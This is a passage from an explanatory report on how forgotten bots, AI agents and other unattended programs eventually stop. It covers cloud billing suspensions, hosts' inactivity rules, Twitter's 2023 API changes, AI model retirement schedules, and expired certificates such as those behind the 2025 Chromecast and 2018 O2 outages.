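| 30 May | The closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the contents |

An owner who notices early can undo this quickly. After the owner pays the full debt by credit card, AWS normally restores services within minutes, though it can take up to 24 hours. Customers who pay in other ways have to contact AWS support. In *AWS account still suspended 5 days after payment*, a customer reported that their company's applications were still offline five days after they paid through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system.

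When AWS closes an account, the owner's domain stops working before the data is deleted. AWS sends daily notices for five days after the closure, then suspends any domain the owner registered through Route 53, its domain service. If the domain is registered with Amazon's own registrar, AWS deletes it 30 days later. If the registrar is Gandi, AWS hands the domain over to Gandi when the account closes permanently. Programs on other hosts can also break if they use the domain. If the owner's only email address is on that domain, AWS's later warnings will not arrive.

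AWS keeps an account's contents for 90 days after the owner closes it on purpose, but for 60 days after AWS closes it over a debt. Older advice gave debtors longer. The customer who started *Account Suspension Timeline* understood that an account would be closed 30 days after suspension and terminated 90 days later, a total of 120 days from suspension instead of the present 90.

Even deliberately closing an AWS account does not stop everything. CloudTrail, which records account activity, can keep delivering records after the account closes unless the owner deleted the recording job beforehand. Subscriptions to other companies' software through AWS also continue until the customer cancels them.

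### Unpaid bills at other hosts

Google may stop a customer's services as soon as a bank declines a payment, according to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*. If the customer has entered a backup card, Google charges that first. Otherwise it may suspend the billing account, which stops every service in every project linked to it. One expired card can therefore stop dozens of unrelated programs at once. The suspension also cuts off prepaid use of Gemini, Google's family of language models, so an AI agent with months of credit left can stop because of a small unpaid bill for something else.

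Google removes some resources after a "protracted period" but doesn't specify how many days that is. Customers' reports, which nobody seems to have checked, suggest the period can be short. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, elec2rak described losing a machine and almost ten years of data after paying about a month late. In *Billing Account Suspended*, a customer with an expired card and a balance of $403.81 wrote that Google had given three business days' notice before deleting the project.

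Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, shuts down unpaid accounts more gradually. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* describes a "past due" state in which everything still works. If the debt remains, Microsoft takes the customer's machines offline and later disables the subscription, which makes the storage read-only. For pay-as-you-go customers, Microsoft deletes the data 90 days after the service ends, according to *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*.

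DigitalOcean, a smaller host, charges the customer's main card on the first day of each month and then tries any other payment method on file. If all of them fail, existing servers keep running for a time before the company powers them down, and it may then delete them. The May 2026 version of DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* states that the company publishes no fixed timelines for these stages. An earlier version promised deletion after 14 days of suspension. Once the debt is paid, the customer still has to turn each server back on, so the program would stay off if a relative settled the bill without knowing what the account was for.

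| Host | Days from missed payment to shutdown | Days from shutdown to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | No fixed number | 90 |
| Google Cloud | No fixed number; can follow a declined payment directly | No fixed number |
| Azure, pay-as-you-go | No fixed number | 90 |
| DigitalOcean | No fixed number | No fixed number; formerly 14 |

Some smaller companies do commit to a shutdown date. Suzko retries the payment every day and suspends the service at the end of day 7 (*When invoices go overdue*). Liquid Web allows 14 days from the past-due notice (*Past Due Invoice*). At the storage company Wasabi, services usually stay active for 30 days and suspension begins on day 31 (*Pay-Go*). If these are typical, the warning period adds only a few weeks to a forgotten program's life, whereas an absent owner's card has on average two years left before it expires.

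### Rules that stop programs without any debt

Hosts also remove accounts whose owners owe nothing. This can stop abandoned automation only if the host checks whether a person still uses the account, because an abandoned program may still be active.

Microsoft classes an Azure subscription as unused after more than 12 months with no usage, activity or open support request. It then gives 30 days' notice, blocks the subscription and deletes it 90 days later. Microsoft began applying this rule in November 2024, according to Licensing School's *Unused Azure Subscriptions*. A script that runs every night presumably counts as usage, so the rule would not stop it even if nobody reads its output anymore.

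On Google Cloud, too, a program that nobody owns can keep running while somebody pays the bill. A project can lose its last owner when the Google accounts of everyone responsible for it no longer exist. Unless the project's logs show recent API activity or it is linked to a billing account, Google Cloud then marks it for deletion and deletes it about 30 days later. Google tells billing administrators how to stop the charges on an ownerless project without regaining access to it, which suggests that customers do end up paying for projects they can't access.

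GitHub's 60-day rule is stricter because it applies even to scheduled jobs that are working. The rule is meant to prevent unnecessary runs, according to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*. For the same reason, scheduled workflows start out disabled in copies of public repositories. A workflow that saves its results in its own repository may create enough activity to avoid being disabled, and gautamkrishnar has published an add-on that keeps schedules running in inactive repositories.

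The 60-day limit covers only public repositories, so it may never affect a company's forgotten nightly job. But a schedule in a private repository can depend on one employee. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a customer planning to move one to two thousand repositories to GitHub cites GitHub's documentation as saying that a schedule stops when the person who last set it leaves the organisation. The customer asked how anyone could re-enable so many jobs by hand. Buildkite, another service for automated jobs, removed this dependency. Its *Schedules no longer have a user* explains that schedules created since 2019 have never belonged to a person. This is convenient for a large company, but it also means that a schedule can keep running after everyone who knew its purpose has left.

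### The end of free hosting at Heroku

Heroku, a hosting service owned by Salesforce, withdrew its free plans in 2022. In its announcement, Heroku said this was because fraud and abuse of those plans were taking up too much of its staff's effort. It planned two steps, which affected different programs.

On 26 October 2022, Heroku began deleting accounts that had been inactive for over a year. The notice reproduced in Heroku's *Deletion of your data is pending unless you act now* gave owners 30 days to log in, and a single login was enough to keep the account. Heroku also said in *What happens if I take no action on my inactive account?* that it would keep paid apps even if the account was inactive.

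The second step, on 28 November, ended the free plans. An app on a free "dyno", Heroku's name for the container that runs it, kept running only if its owner chose a paid plan. Otherwise, Heroku scaled the app to zero, so no copy of it ran, and marked its free database for deletion. Heroku also warned that timed jobs on free dynos would fail. At the prices in the original announcement, the cheapest dyno cost $7 a month and the cheapest database $9, so an app that needed both went from costing nothing to $192 a year, which many owners could have afforded if they were still there to choose a paid plan.

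Heroku automatically converted the free databases of its Enterprise accounts to a paid plan, so they kept running even if neglected, while neglected databases on personal accounts faced deletion. According to Heroku's *Will my free data add-ons be automatically converted to paying ones*, Enterprise customers' invoices would not change immediately.

### Servers that did nothing for six months

Companies also keep unused machines in their own data centres. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, examined nearly 4,000 business servers and found that 30 per cent were comatose, meaning they had delivered no information or computing service for at least six months. The figure excludes machines waiting to go into service.

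The data covered five data centres in 2014 and came from TSO Logic, which sells software for finding this kind of waste. Koomey and Taylor applied the 30 per cent to an estimated 35 million servers worldwide to get about 10 million comatose ones. Earlier estimates from McKinsey and the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, had also put the share at up to 30 per cent, but five sites are a weak basis for a world total.

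Koomey and Taylor's follow-up study, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (2017), used measurements from 2015 and added seven data centres to the original five, one of which had withdrawn its data. The enlarged sample contained more than 16,000 physical servers, along with 32,000 virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one), according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*.

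| Group | Year measured | Share comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Original five data centres | 2014 | 30% |
| The four that stayed in the study | 2014 | 34% |
| The same four | 2015 | 8% |
| Seven new data centres | 2015 | 23% |
| Original five and new seven together | 2014 and 2015 | 25% |
| Virtual machines | 2015 | About 30% |

The share fell from 34 to 8 per cent after managers saw the first results and acted. Some of these sites also added servers, which lowers the share even if nobody removes anything. But growth alone could explain the fall only if the number of servers had more than quadrupled, so the companies must have switched many machines off or put them back to work. Koomey and Taylor treat 25 per cent as the better estimate for companies that have not yet looked for the problem.

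The result for virtual machines is more relevant to cloud hosting, because cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines rather than whole computers. Creating a virtual machine requires no new hardware, so it is easy to forget. But the measurements are more than ten years old, and the sites were customers of one software company, not a random sample.

Comatose servers are evidence that companies go on paying for forgotten servers, but not that forgotten programs go on running. Koomey and Taylor divided the observation period into quarter-hours and called a server active if it showed signs of work in at least 5 per cent of them. Servers with less activity were idle, and those with none were comatose. The emoji bot from the first section, which posts every three hours, would show activity in 8 of the 96 quarter-hours in a day, or 8.3 per cent, so a server running only that bot would count as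 active. A server running only a nightly backup would show activity in about 1 per cent and count as idle. Any abandoned script that still did detectable work would therefore have put its server in the active or idle group.

The paper also gives its study period as six months but counts only 5,760 quarter-hours, which is 60 days, and doesn't explain the difference. If 60 days is correct, some of the servers it calls comatose may have been doing work that runs only once a quarter or once a year.

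### Why an organisation goes on paying

Someone who pays for a cloud account with a personal card must at least enter a new expiry date every few years. A server in a company's own data centre needs no such update, because the company has already bought the machine and the remaining cost is mostly electricity. In 2012, participants in an Uptime Institute programme identified about 20,000 comatose servers. Shutting them down saved 5 megawatts, plus 4 more for cooling and other equipment. That is about 450 watts per server, too little to stand out in a data centre's electricity bill.

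Rented machines can be almost as well hidden. Microsoft lets business customers of Azure pay by invoice instead of by card. One invoice may cover hundreds of machines, and the person who approves it probably does not know what each one is for. To stop paying for a forgotten server, somebody has to identify it and risk being wrong, because, as Koomey and Taylor point out, low processor and memory use does not prove a server is unneeded. Employees may have little reason to take that risk, since they may have to answer for any damage, and someone else pays the small cost of leaving the server on.

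This arrangement prevents an expired payment card from shutting down any of the machines, but it also puts them all under the same management. The managers can then audit the machines and remove hundreds of forgotten servers within a year, as happened at the four data centres.

Organisations can miss payments for the same reasons as individuals. Some Azure business customers pay by card, and Microsoft lets services on some inactive business accounts keep running until something such as the payment method expires. Shah (2026) wrote on Microsoft's help forum in March that an organisation had missed its Azure payments because an employee had left, and that its applications were still not running after it had paid.

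## Withdrawn interfaces: Twitter's free access in 2023 and retired AI models

A program whose bills are paid can still stop if another company withdraws an interface it uses. Twitter ended free access to its interface in April 2023, which affected thousands of developers. AI companies retire models several times a year, and every program that requests a retired model by name then gets an error.

### Two months of changing dates

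On 1 February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API on 9 February, as Vice reported in *Twitter’s Latest Chaotic Move Will Kill the Site’s Best Bots*. Mendoza (2023), in *RIP Twitter bots*, expected thousands of bots to disappear within a week. One at risk was Earthquake Robot, which tweeted about every earthquake above magnitude 5.0.

After heavy criticism, Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, promised free access for bots that posted good content, according to *Twitter announces new API with only free, basic, and enterprise levels*. Twitter postponed the end of free access to 13 February, then postponed it again without setting a new date.

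Twitter (2023) announced the new plans in an email to developers on 29 March. The Free plan let one app publish up to 1,500 tweets a month but not read any. (An app is a program's connection to Twitter, with its own keys.) The Basic plan cost $100 a month and let an app publish 50,000 tweets and read 10,000. Developers who needed more had to apply for an Enterprise plan, which cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. Twitter said it would end the old plans by 29 April at the latest.

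The suspensions seem to have begun on Tuesday 4 April, six days after that email. Engadget's *Twitter shut off its free API* (2023) reports that WordPress.com briefly lost the ability to share its customers' posts. Echobox, which makes a tool for publishers, had tried to sign up for the Enterprise plan as soon as Twitter announced it, but received no reply and lost access.

### One service and 58,440 bots

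Cheap Bots Done Quick was a website where people could make a Twitter bot with very little programming. Users wrote phrases, and rules for combining them, in a simple language called Tracery, and the website generated the tweets and posted them on a schedule. Graham (2017) taught this method to historians in *An Introduction to Twitter Bots with Tracery*.

*Twitter's free API is gone and apps are breaking as a result* (Haslam, 2023) reproduces the service's farewell message, which appeared on 6 April and began "After 8 years and 58440 bots". That figure counts every bot people had made with the service, about 20 a day, and not just those still active when it closed. Many had probably stopped long before. If people made bots at a steady pace, and each bot had the invented hazard rate of 59 per cent a year from the first section, about 8,200 would still have been running in April 2023. The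 real number does not seem to have been published.

The closure was a common-mode failure. The bots had different authors and subjects, but they all reached Twitter through one service, so those still active lost their connection together. Even an attentive owner could only rebuild the bot somewhere else.

The same thing had happened in June 2018, when Twitter banned the service without warning its owner, George Buckenham. Some of its bots had allegedly been spamming hashtags, but the ban stopped the others too. The Next Web (2018) reports that these included popular bots such as @tinycarebot, which had 125,000 followers. That time, the service removed the offending bots and later resumed.

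Twitter's new posting limits in 2023 made it hard for the service to continue. If Twitter counted the service as one app, all its bots would have had to share the Free plan's 1,500 tweets a month. The emoji bot from the first section posts every three hours, or about 240 times a month, so the Free plan would have covered six such bots and the Basic plan about 208. Each of those bots could have run for free if its owner had connected it to Twitter separately.

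### Restoring a suspended bot by hand

For a bot with its own connection, suspension did not have to be the end. Techrights (2023) reproduces the notice Twitter sent when it suspended the website's chat bot in April, more than two weeks after the first suspensions. It told the owner how to reactivate the app for free:

1. Sign up for the Free or Basic plan on Twitter's developer website.
2. Choose which apps to keep, one on the Free plan or two on Basic. Twitter then reactivates them automatically.
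3. Change the program's code to use version 2 of the API, except for uploading media, which stayed on version 1.1.

Techrights removed the Twitter connection from its bot instead.

Alan Levine, who writes CogDogBlog, spent part of a week restoring about four accounts. One was @isamericagrate, a bot he had made in 2016 that took its sentences from a Google spreadsheet. He found a button marked "Downgrade to Free" on the developer website, created a new project and moved the old app into it. He then generated new keys and pasted them into the spreadsheet, and the bot started posting again. He had not rewritten the code for version 2 of the API, so he expected the bot to stop for good once Twitter switched off version 1.1.

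Some of the clearest examples of abandoned automation in the Twitter case were bots that Levine's students had made with a similar spreadsheet, on a course he taught in 2017 and 2018. At least three bots from about 2018 were still posting until the week he wrote, although the students had long since moved on. The bots had apparently run for about five years on free services, with no payment card that could expire. To restore a bot, the student who made it would have had to remember it, log in to the right account and repeat Levine's steps.

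### Whether attention or money decided

A bot that only posted, stayed within 1,500 tweets a month and had its own connection could keep running without payment. Its survival depended on whether someone saw the notice and thought the bot was worth an afternoon's work. Some owners saw the notice and chose not to act. Dave Winer, a veteran software developer, wrote that if the changes broke his software, "so be it", according to *New Twitter API Tiers* (2023).

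Bots that had to read tweets could not use the Free plan. Nieman Lab's bot, Fuego, collected links that journalists and technologists had shared on Twitter. The lab shut it down after Twitter asked for more than $42,000 for access, according to The Desk's *Nieman Journalism Lab shuts down Twitter bot ‘Fuego’* (2023). The lab was still looking after Fuego and closed it because of the price.

It is often hard to separate bots that stopped because they lost access from bots that their owners chose to shut down. Liberate Science had run bots since 2017 that announced new preprints, which are research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. In *Shutting down our preprint bots* (2023), it explained that automating the bots had come to cost about $600 a year and that it could not rely on the 1,500-tweet limit being enough. It also cited the number of people leaving Twitter and the replacement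 bots that volunteers had built on Mastodon. Liberate Science deliberately shut down its bots in February, before the suspensions began.

An intermediary company could also keep an automation running without any work from its owner. Squires (2023) used Zapier, a service that connects other companies' software, to tweet his blog posts automatically, and had no plans to use Twitter for anything else. On 10 February, Zapier told its customers that it had found a way to keep their Twitter automations running for the time being and that they did not need to do anything. This fix helped all its customers at once, but a shared service could also stop every bot that relied on it, as Cheap Bots Done Quick did when it closed.

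Over several weeks in spring 2023, Twitter suspended API access for some of its most popular automated accounts, including many that posted pictures of animals, according to a Mashable report reposted by youtubeister (2023). These bots lost access even though their owners were still active enough to post farewells.

So whether many small posting bots survived probably depended on whether their owners were paying attention, while money mattered more for bots that read tweets or shared one connection. Nobody seems to have counted how many bots fell into each group. The ZKM register, for example, records the end of free access as a single event. The change also made counting harder. According to *Social Bots* (2023), researchers cancelled or suspended many projects, including studies of bots, because they lost free access. Nieman Lab calculated that the Basic plan's monthly reading allowance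 was 0.3 per cent of what researchers could previously collect free in one day.

### The end of free posting in 2026

An owner who restored a bot in 2023 and then forgot about it got less than three more years of free access. In February 2026, X, formerly Twitter, moved active users of its free plan to pay-per-use pricing and gave them a one-time $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). Only apps that X regards as public utilities kept free access.

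OpenTweet's *Is the X API free in 2026?* (2026), a page from a company that sells a posting tool, gives the price as about $0.015 per post, or $0.20 if the post contains a link. The $10 voucher would pay for 666 posts without links, enough to run the emoji bot for 83 days at eight posts a day. A bot that posted a news link eight times a day would use up the voucher in just over six days.

Regular payments can keep such a bot running, but it then depends on a card that its owner may have forgotten. X can automatically charge a saved payment method to add credit when the balance falls below a chosen level, but not once the balance is at or below zero. If the card fails and the credit runs out, someone has to add money by hand before the bot can post again, even if the card has since started working.

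Owners who did nothing in April 2023 lost access, but X later moved customers on its old Basic plan to pay-per-use unless they opted out before 1 June 2026. Opting out meant losing access, according to maxrave.dev's *X is moving legacy Basic API plans to pay-per-use*. An owner who ignored the message therefore kept access, at least while there was credit to pay for it.

### Deprecated interfaces that still work

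When Levine restored his bots, Twitter was phasing out version 1.1 of its API, but that version still answered requests. His bots could also read tweets through it, which the Free plan was not supposed to allow.

AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs when something calls them, deprecates runtimes without removing them. As developers generally understand AWS's policy, a function can still run after AWS deprecates its runtime, but AWS stops supplying security fixes and eventually prevents customers from changing the function's code. This restriction doesn't affect an abandoned function, because nobody is updating it, but an owner who comes back to fix a bug has to move the function to a newer runtime first. Even under this policy, a function that calls another company's API still depends on that company.

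OpenAI has used a temporary version of the same approach for fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability in January 2027. OpenAI says programs can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until the underlying base model is retired.

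### How long an AI agent can use one model

An AI agent depends on its language model for every decision. If the agent's code names one commercial model, as in the Bluesky tutorial from the first section, the agent stops working when the provider retires that model. It won't work again until someone changes the name in the code, which may take a minute.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* list when each company gave notice of a model's retirement and when the model stops responding to requests. Most model names contain a date, which the table uses as the release date, although public release can come some days later. The last column gives the longest time an agent could have run using only that model name. Retirement dates after mid-November 2026 are the companies' plans.

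| Model name | Release date | Notice | Retirement | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 29 February 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
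| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| claude-sonnet-4-20250514 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | 19 February 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |

The models were available for a median of 18 months and a mean of about 20. An operator who set up an agent at a random point in its model's availability would have about ten months left on average, while a four-year payment card at a random point in its term has an average of two years left. An unattended agent tied to one of these model names would therefore usually lose its model before its card expired.

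The table includes only models with a retirement date, so these eight are not a random sample, and some models without a date may last longer. Anthropic gives its active models a date before which it does not expect to retire them, usually a year after release. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name.

The companies also differ in how much notice they give. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and its most recent notices have been only a day or two longer. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, except where safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. But it gave only three months for GPT-4o, and its list of retired models includes no reason. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks for models with "preview" in their name.

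Both companies email customers who are still using a model that is about to be retired, but this doesn't help if nobody reads the inbox. A program could also get a model's shutdown date from OpenAI's API, though an AI agent that did so might not be able to migrate itself.

A model's retirement is another common-mode failure. Make, an automation platform, lets people build chains of actions called scenarios, some of which include a language model. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned that every scenario using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Make left its customers to replace the model themselves.

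### Retirement from a chat product and from the API

When a model is reported as gone, it has often been removed only from a chat product and not from the API. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* that OpenAI set o3's removal from ChatGPT for 26 August 2026, but programs can use it through the API until 11 December. Hong reported in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Anthropic planned to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the menu on its chat website on 15 May. Its API retirement date is more than six months later.

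A model's retirement date can also depend on which company runs it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud sets its own schedule for the Claude models it operates, and its date for Haiku was 23 August, according to nocode.tech. Two agents using the same model could therefore have stopped four months apart.

### When OpenAI removed the Assistants API

Sometimes a provider withdraws the interface that programs use to reach a model, not just the model itself. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store an assistant on OpenAI's servers, including its instructions, tools and choice of model. A program could then call the assistant by its ID without storing any of this itself.

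OpenAI (2025) announced a year in advance that the Assistants API would close on 26 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that it did. The notice was unusually long, but some users were still unprepared. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote the day after the closure that their organisation's help bot had stopped. A former employee had created the assistant by hand years before, and nobody had kept a copy of its instructions. Every attempt to retrieve them returned a 404 error.

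Another participant knew the interface was closing but not that their own organisation used it. They found out when users complained within hours of the shutdown, and recovered the instructions from a monitoring service's logs. In both cases, someone noticed quickly because other people relied on the program, whereas nobody would have complained if an unused assistant had failed.

The guide recommends turning each assistant into a "prompt", another kind of stored instruction. But in June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw these prompts too, on 30 November. A developer who switched to them on the Assistants API's last day would have had to move again within 96 days.

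Switching to Microsoft's version of the service would not have helped either. In *Will Azure OpenAI Assistants API specifically be deprecated on August 26th?*, Delgado (2026) quoted Microsoft documentation that gave the same retirement date. An earlier forum post had told Azure customers that they could carry on as usual.

### Names that redirect to newer models

Some model names, such as `gpt-3.5-turbo`, refer to whichever version OpenAI has assigned to them. An unattended program that uses one can keep working much longer than a program that uses the name of a fixed version. OpenAI retired the June 2023 version, `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, in September 2024, when it was 15 months old. It recommended the undated name as the replacement and later set that name's retirement for 23 October 2026. An agent set up in June 2023 with the undated name could have run for 40 months.

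Providers can withdraw even model names that end in "latest". OpenAI withdrew `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February 2026 and `gpt-5-chat-latest` on 23 July 2026. Each name pointed to updated versions within one family of models, and OpenAI did not redirect it to the next family.

Microsoft planned to start automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o installations on its Azure cloud to a newer model on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before the old one retired, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a page that monitors such changes. An unattended program using one of these installations could have kept running on a model its operator never chose.

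A redirected request may still fail, because a newer model does not always accept the same settings. Many older programs set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a program sets temperature to anything other than the default. If Anthropic redirected an old model name to one of those models, some programs would stop at once. Programs that still get an answer may behave differently without anyone noticing.

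### Models that no developer can withdraw

Companies may keep the models they retire. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. But an agent can't use weights that only Anthropic holds. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but they have to contact OpenAI's sales team, which an absent operator will not do.

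The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can stop supporting the model or take down the original files, but it can't remove copies from other people's computers. An agent with its own copy therefore avoids both the retirement dates in the table and a model company's inference fees.

An agent that uses an open-weight model still needs a computer powerful enough to run it. A company that rents out access to open-weight models can drop an old one just as OpenAI does, so the operator is fully protected only if they control the machine. A laptop can be enough. Simon Willison, a programmer, published instructions for building Mastodon bots days after Twitter's announcement (Willison (2023), in *Building Mastodon bots with GitHub Actions and toot*). In November 2026 he was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, on his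 laptop. Closing the lid would stop an unattended agent on such a laptop, but the agent would no longer depend on a model company.

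## Expired certificates and access keys that do not expire

A certificate contains its own expiry date, so it can disable a working program years after it is issued without anyone making a decision, whereas a company that retires an interface has to choose a date. The access keys that programs use for cloud services often have no expiry date, and they can still work after the people who created them have left their jobs.

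### What a certificate proves

When a program opens a secure connection to a website, the site's server sends a certificate that links the site's domain name to a public key, then proves that it holds the matching private key. An organisation called a certificate authority has already signed the certificate to show that it is genuine, after checking that the applicant controlled the domain.

The program also has to check the authority's signature, which it does by following a chain of certificates. The key in an intermediate certificate verifies the signature on the server's certificate, and the key in a root certificate verifies the signature on the intermediate. The program already has a copy of the root, which came with its operating system, browser or runtime. Each certificate in the chain has its own end date, and the check can fail if any of them has expired. A server's certificate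 lasts for months. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, require a new root to last between about 8 and 25 years.

Bluesky renews its own server's certificate, but the emoji bot from the first section checks that certificate against a list of trusted roots on the bot's machine. If Bluesky switched to a newer root that was missing from the list because nobody had updated the machine, the bot would fail to connect, even though Bluesky's certificate was valid.

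The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for end dates. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and the domain may since have changed hands. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but programs then have to check its status with a separate service, which can be slow, out of date or unreachable. A program can enforce an end date using only its own clock. An early end date also limits the harm from certificates issued by mistake and makes it easier to replace a weak encryption method.

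### The Chromecast outage of March 2025

A Chromecast is a small device that plays internet video on a television. Google installs a key pair and a device certificate in each one at the factory, according to TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning*. Before a phone app plays anything, it uses this certificate and an intermediate certificate belonging to Google to check that Google made the device.

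For the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, that intermediate certificate was valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025, according to Cyber Security News. This is exactly 3,650 days, or ten years without the leap days. A device bought two years after the certificate was issued had only eight years left. The certificate expired at 16:44 UTC on a Sunday, as Thomson (2025) reports, and apps began rejecting otherwise working devices.

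*Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reproduces the error message, which suggested that outdated firmware (the device's built-in software) might be to blame. Many owners responded by resetting their Chromecast to its factory settings, and some said they were following Google's own troubleshooting guide. After a reset, the Google Home app could not set the device up again. The reset also erased the Wi-Fi details, so the device couldn't download a repair.

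Google (2025) warned owners on 10 March not to reset their devices and began sending out new firmware on 13 March. It declared the problem fixed on 17 March, eight days after the certificate expired. Owners who had reset their devices needed a new version of the app, which reached everyone on 20 March. Google's posts did not mention a certificate. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* reports that users and independent researchers had traced the cause themselves.

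The repair depended on Google and required little from owners, so those who had forgotten about their Chromecast were better off than those who tried to fix it. A device that stayed connected could receive the new firmware without any help, although some had to be restarted.

Without Google, the outage would probably have been permanent for most people. TechIssuesToday's *Why Google's Chromecast problem isn't a simple fix*, which draws on an analysis by the Reddit user tchebb, describes another possible repair, changing the apps to ignore the expired certificate. But Google would have had to change its own apps, and on iPhones every other company that used Google's casting code would have had to update its app too.

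Some users got around the check with an app called Activity Manager. Others set their phone's date to before 9 March, which let them set up a reset device, though at least one still couldn't play anything. An owner has to be willing to look for these workarounds, and a later app update could have stopped them from working.

### The expired certificate in O2's network

Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile networks, had written a certificate directly into software that the British operator O2 used to manage its customers' data connections. The certificate expired at 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, and the software failed. The disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that it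 also affected users of SoftBank in Japan and of smaller British networks that use O2's network, such as Giffgaff and Tesco Mobile.

O2 had a team working on the problem within 20 minutes, but O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a working fix. They then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and 4G data was not fully back until 3:12 the next morning.

The expiry date was fixed in advance, but O2 could not have planned for it. Ericsson had not told O2 that the software contained such a certificate, and O2's tests of new software were not designed to find one. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps.

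Restarting the software would not have changed the date, so without a maintainer it would presumably have stayed broken. Ericsson said the fault affected two specific versions, so O2's engineers might have restored service without Ericsson by installing another version. An abandoned program has no engineers to do this, and it lacks a customer base like O2's 25 million to report the failure.

### Website certificates with shorter lives

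In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the lifetimes of website certificates in three steps. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour and five abstained. All four members voting on behalf of browsers and other software (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported the change. The first step has taken effect and the rest of the schedule stands, according to a later ballot notice (CA/Browser Forum, 2026).

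The last two columns of the table assume that owners renew each certificate by hand on its last day, and that those who disappear do so at a random moment.

| Date of issue | Maximum validity | Renewals a year | Average days left when the owner disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 199 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 100 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 50 |
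| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 23.5 |

The limits apply only to new certificates. A certificate issued on 14 March 2026 could remain valid until the middle of April 2027, so some sites whose owners have already gone will not fail until then.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also mean more chances for a forgetful owner to miss a renewal. If an owner missed one renewal in twenty, an invented figure, a site with 398-day certificates would get through a year without a lapse about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for a site with 47-day certificates. In practice, an owner who had to renew every few weeks would probably get used to it or automate it.

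TWCA, one of the authorities that abstained, said in a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* that sites that failed to automate might give up secure connections altogether. An abandoned site can't do that, because someone would have to change its settings. Its server would keep running and presenting an expired certificate, and browsers would warn visitors away.

### Automatic renewal

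Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues certificates free of charge, has used 90-day certificates since it launched in 2015. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. The automation uses a protocol called ACME, through which a program on the owner's server requests certificates from the authority. A typical renewal works like this:

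1. A timer starts the renewal program, which reads the current certificate's end date. If that date is still far off, the program stops there. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing 30 days before expiry.
2. If renewal is due, the program asks for a new certificate for the site's domain.
3. Let's Encrypt sets a test, such as publishing a particular piece of text at a particular address on the site.
4. The program publishes the text, and Let's Encrypt fetches it. This proves that the program controls the site at that domain.
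5. Let's Encrypt signs a new certificate. The program downloads it, and the web server starts using it.

The timer starts the program again the next day. No person is involved and no payment card can expire, so an abandoned site can keep a valid certificate for years. A valid certificate is therefore poor evidence that anyone maintains the site.

Automatic renewal still depends on the server running and the domain pointing to it. If the domain registration lapses, the program fails the test in step 3. Let's Encrypt currently accepts a successful test for 30 days but will reduce this to 7 hours by 2028, so almost every renewal will need a new test.

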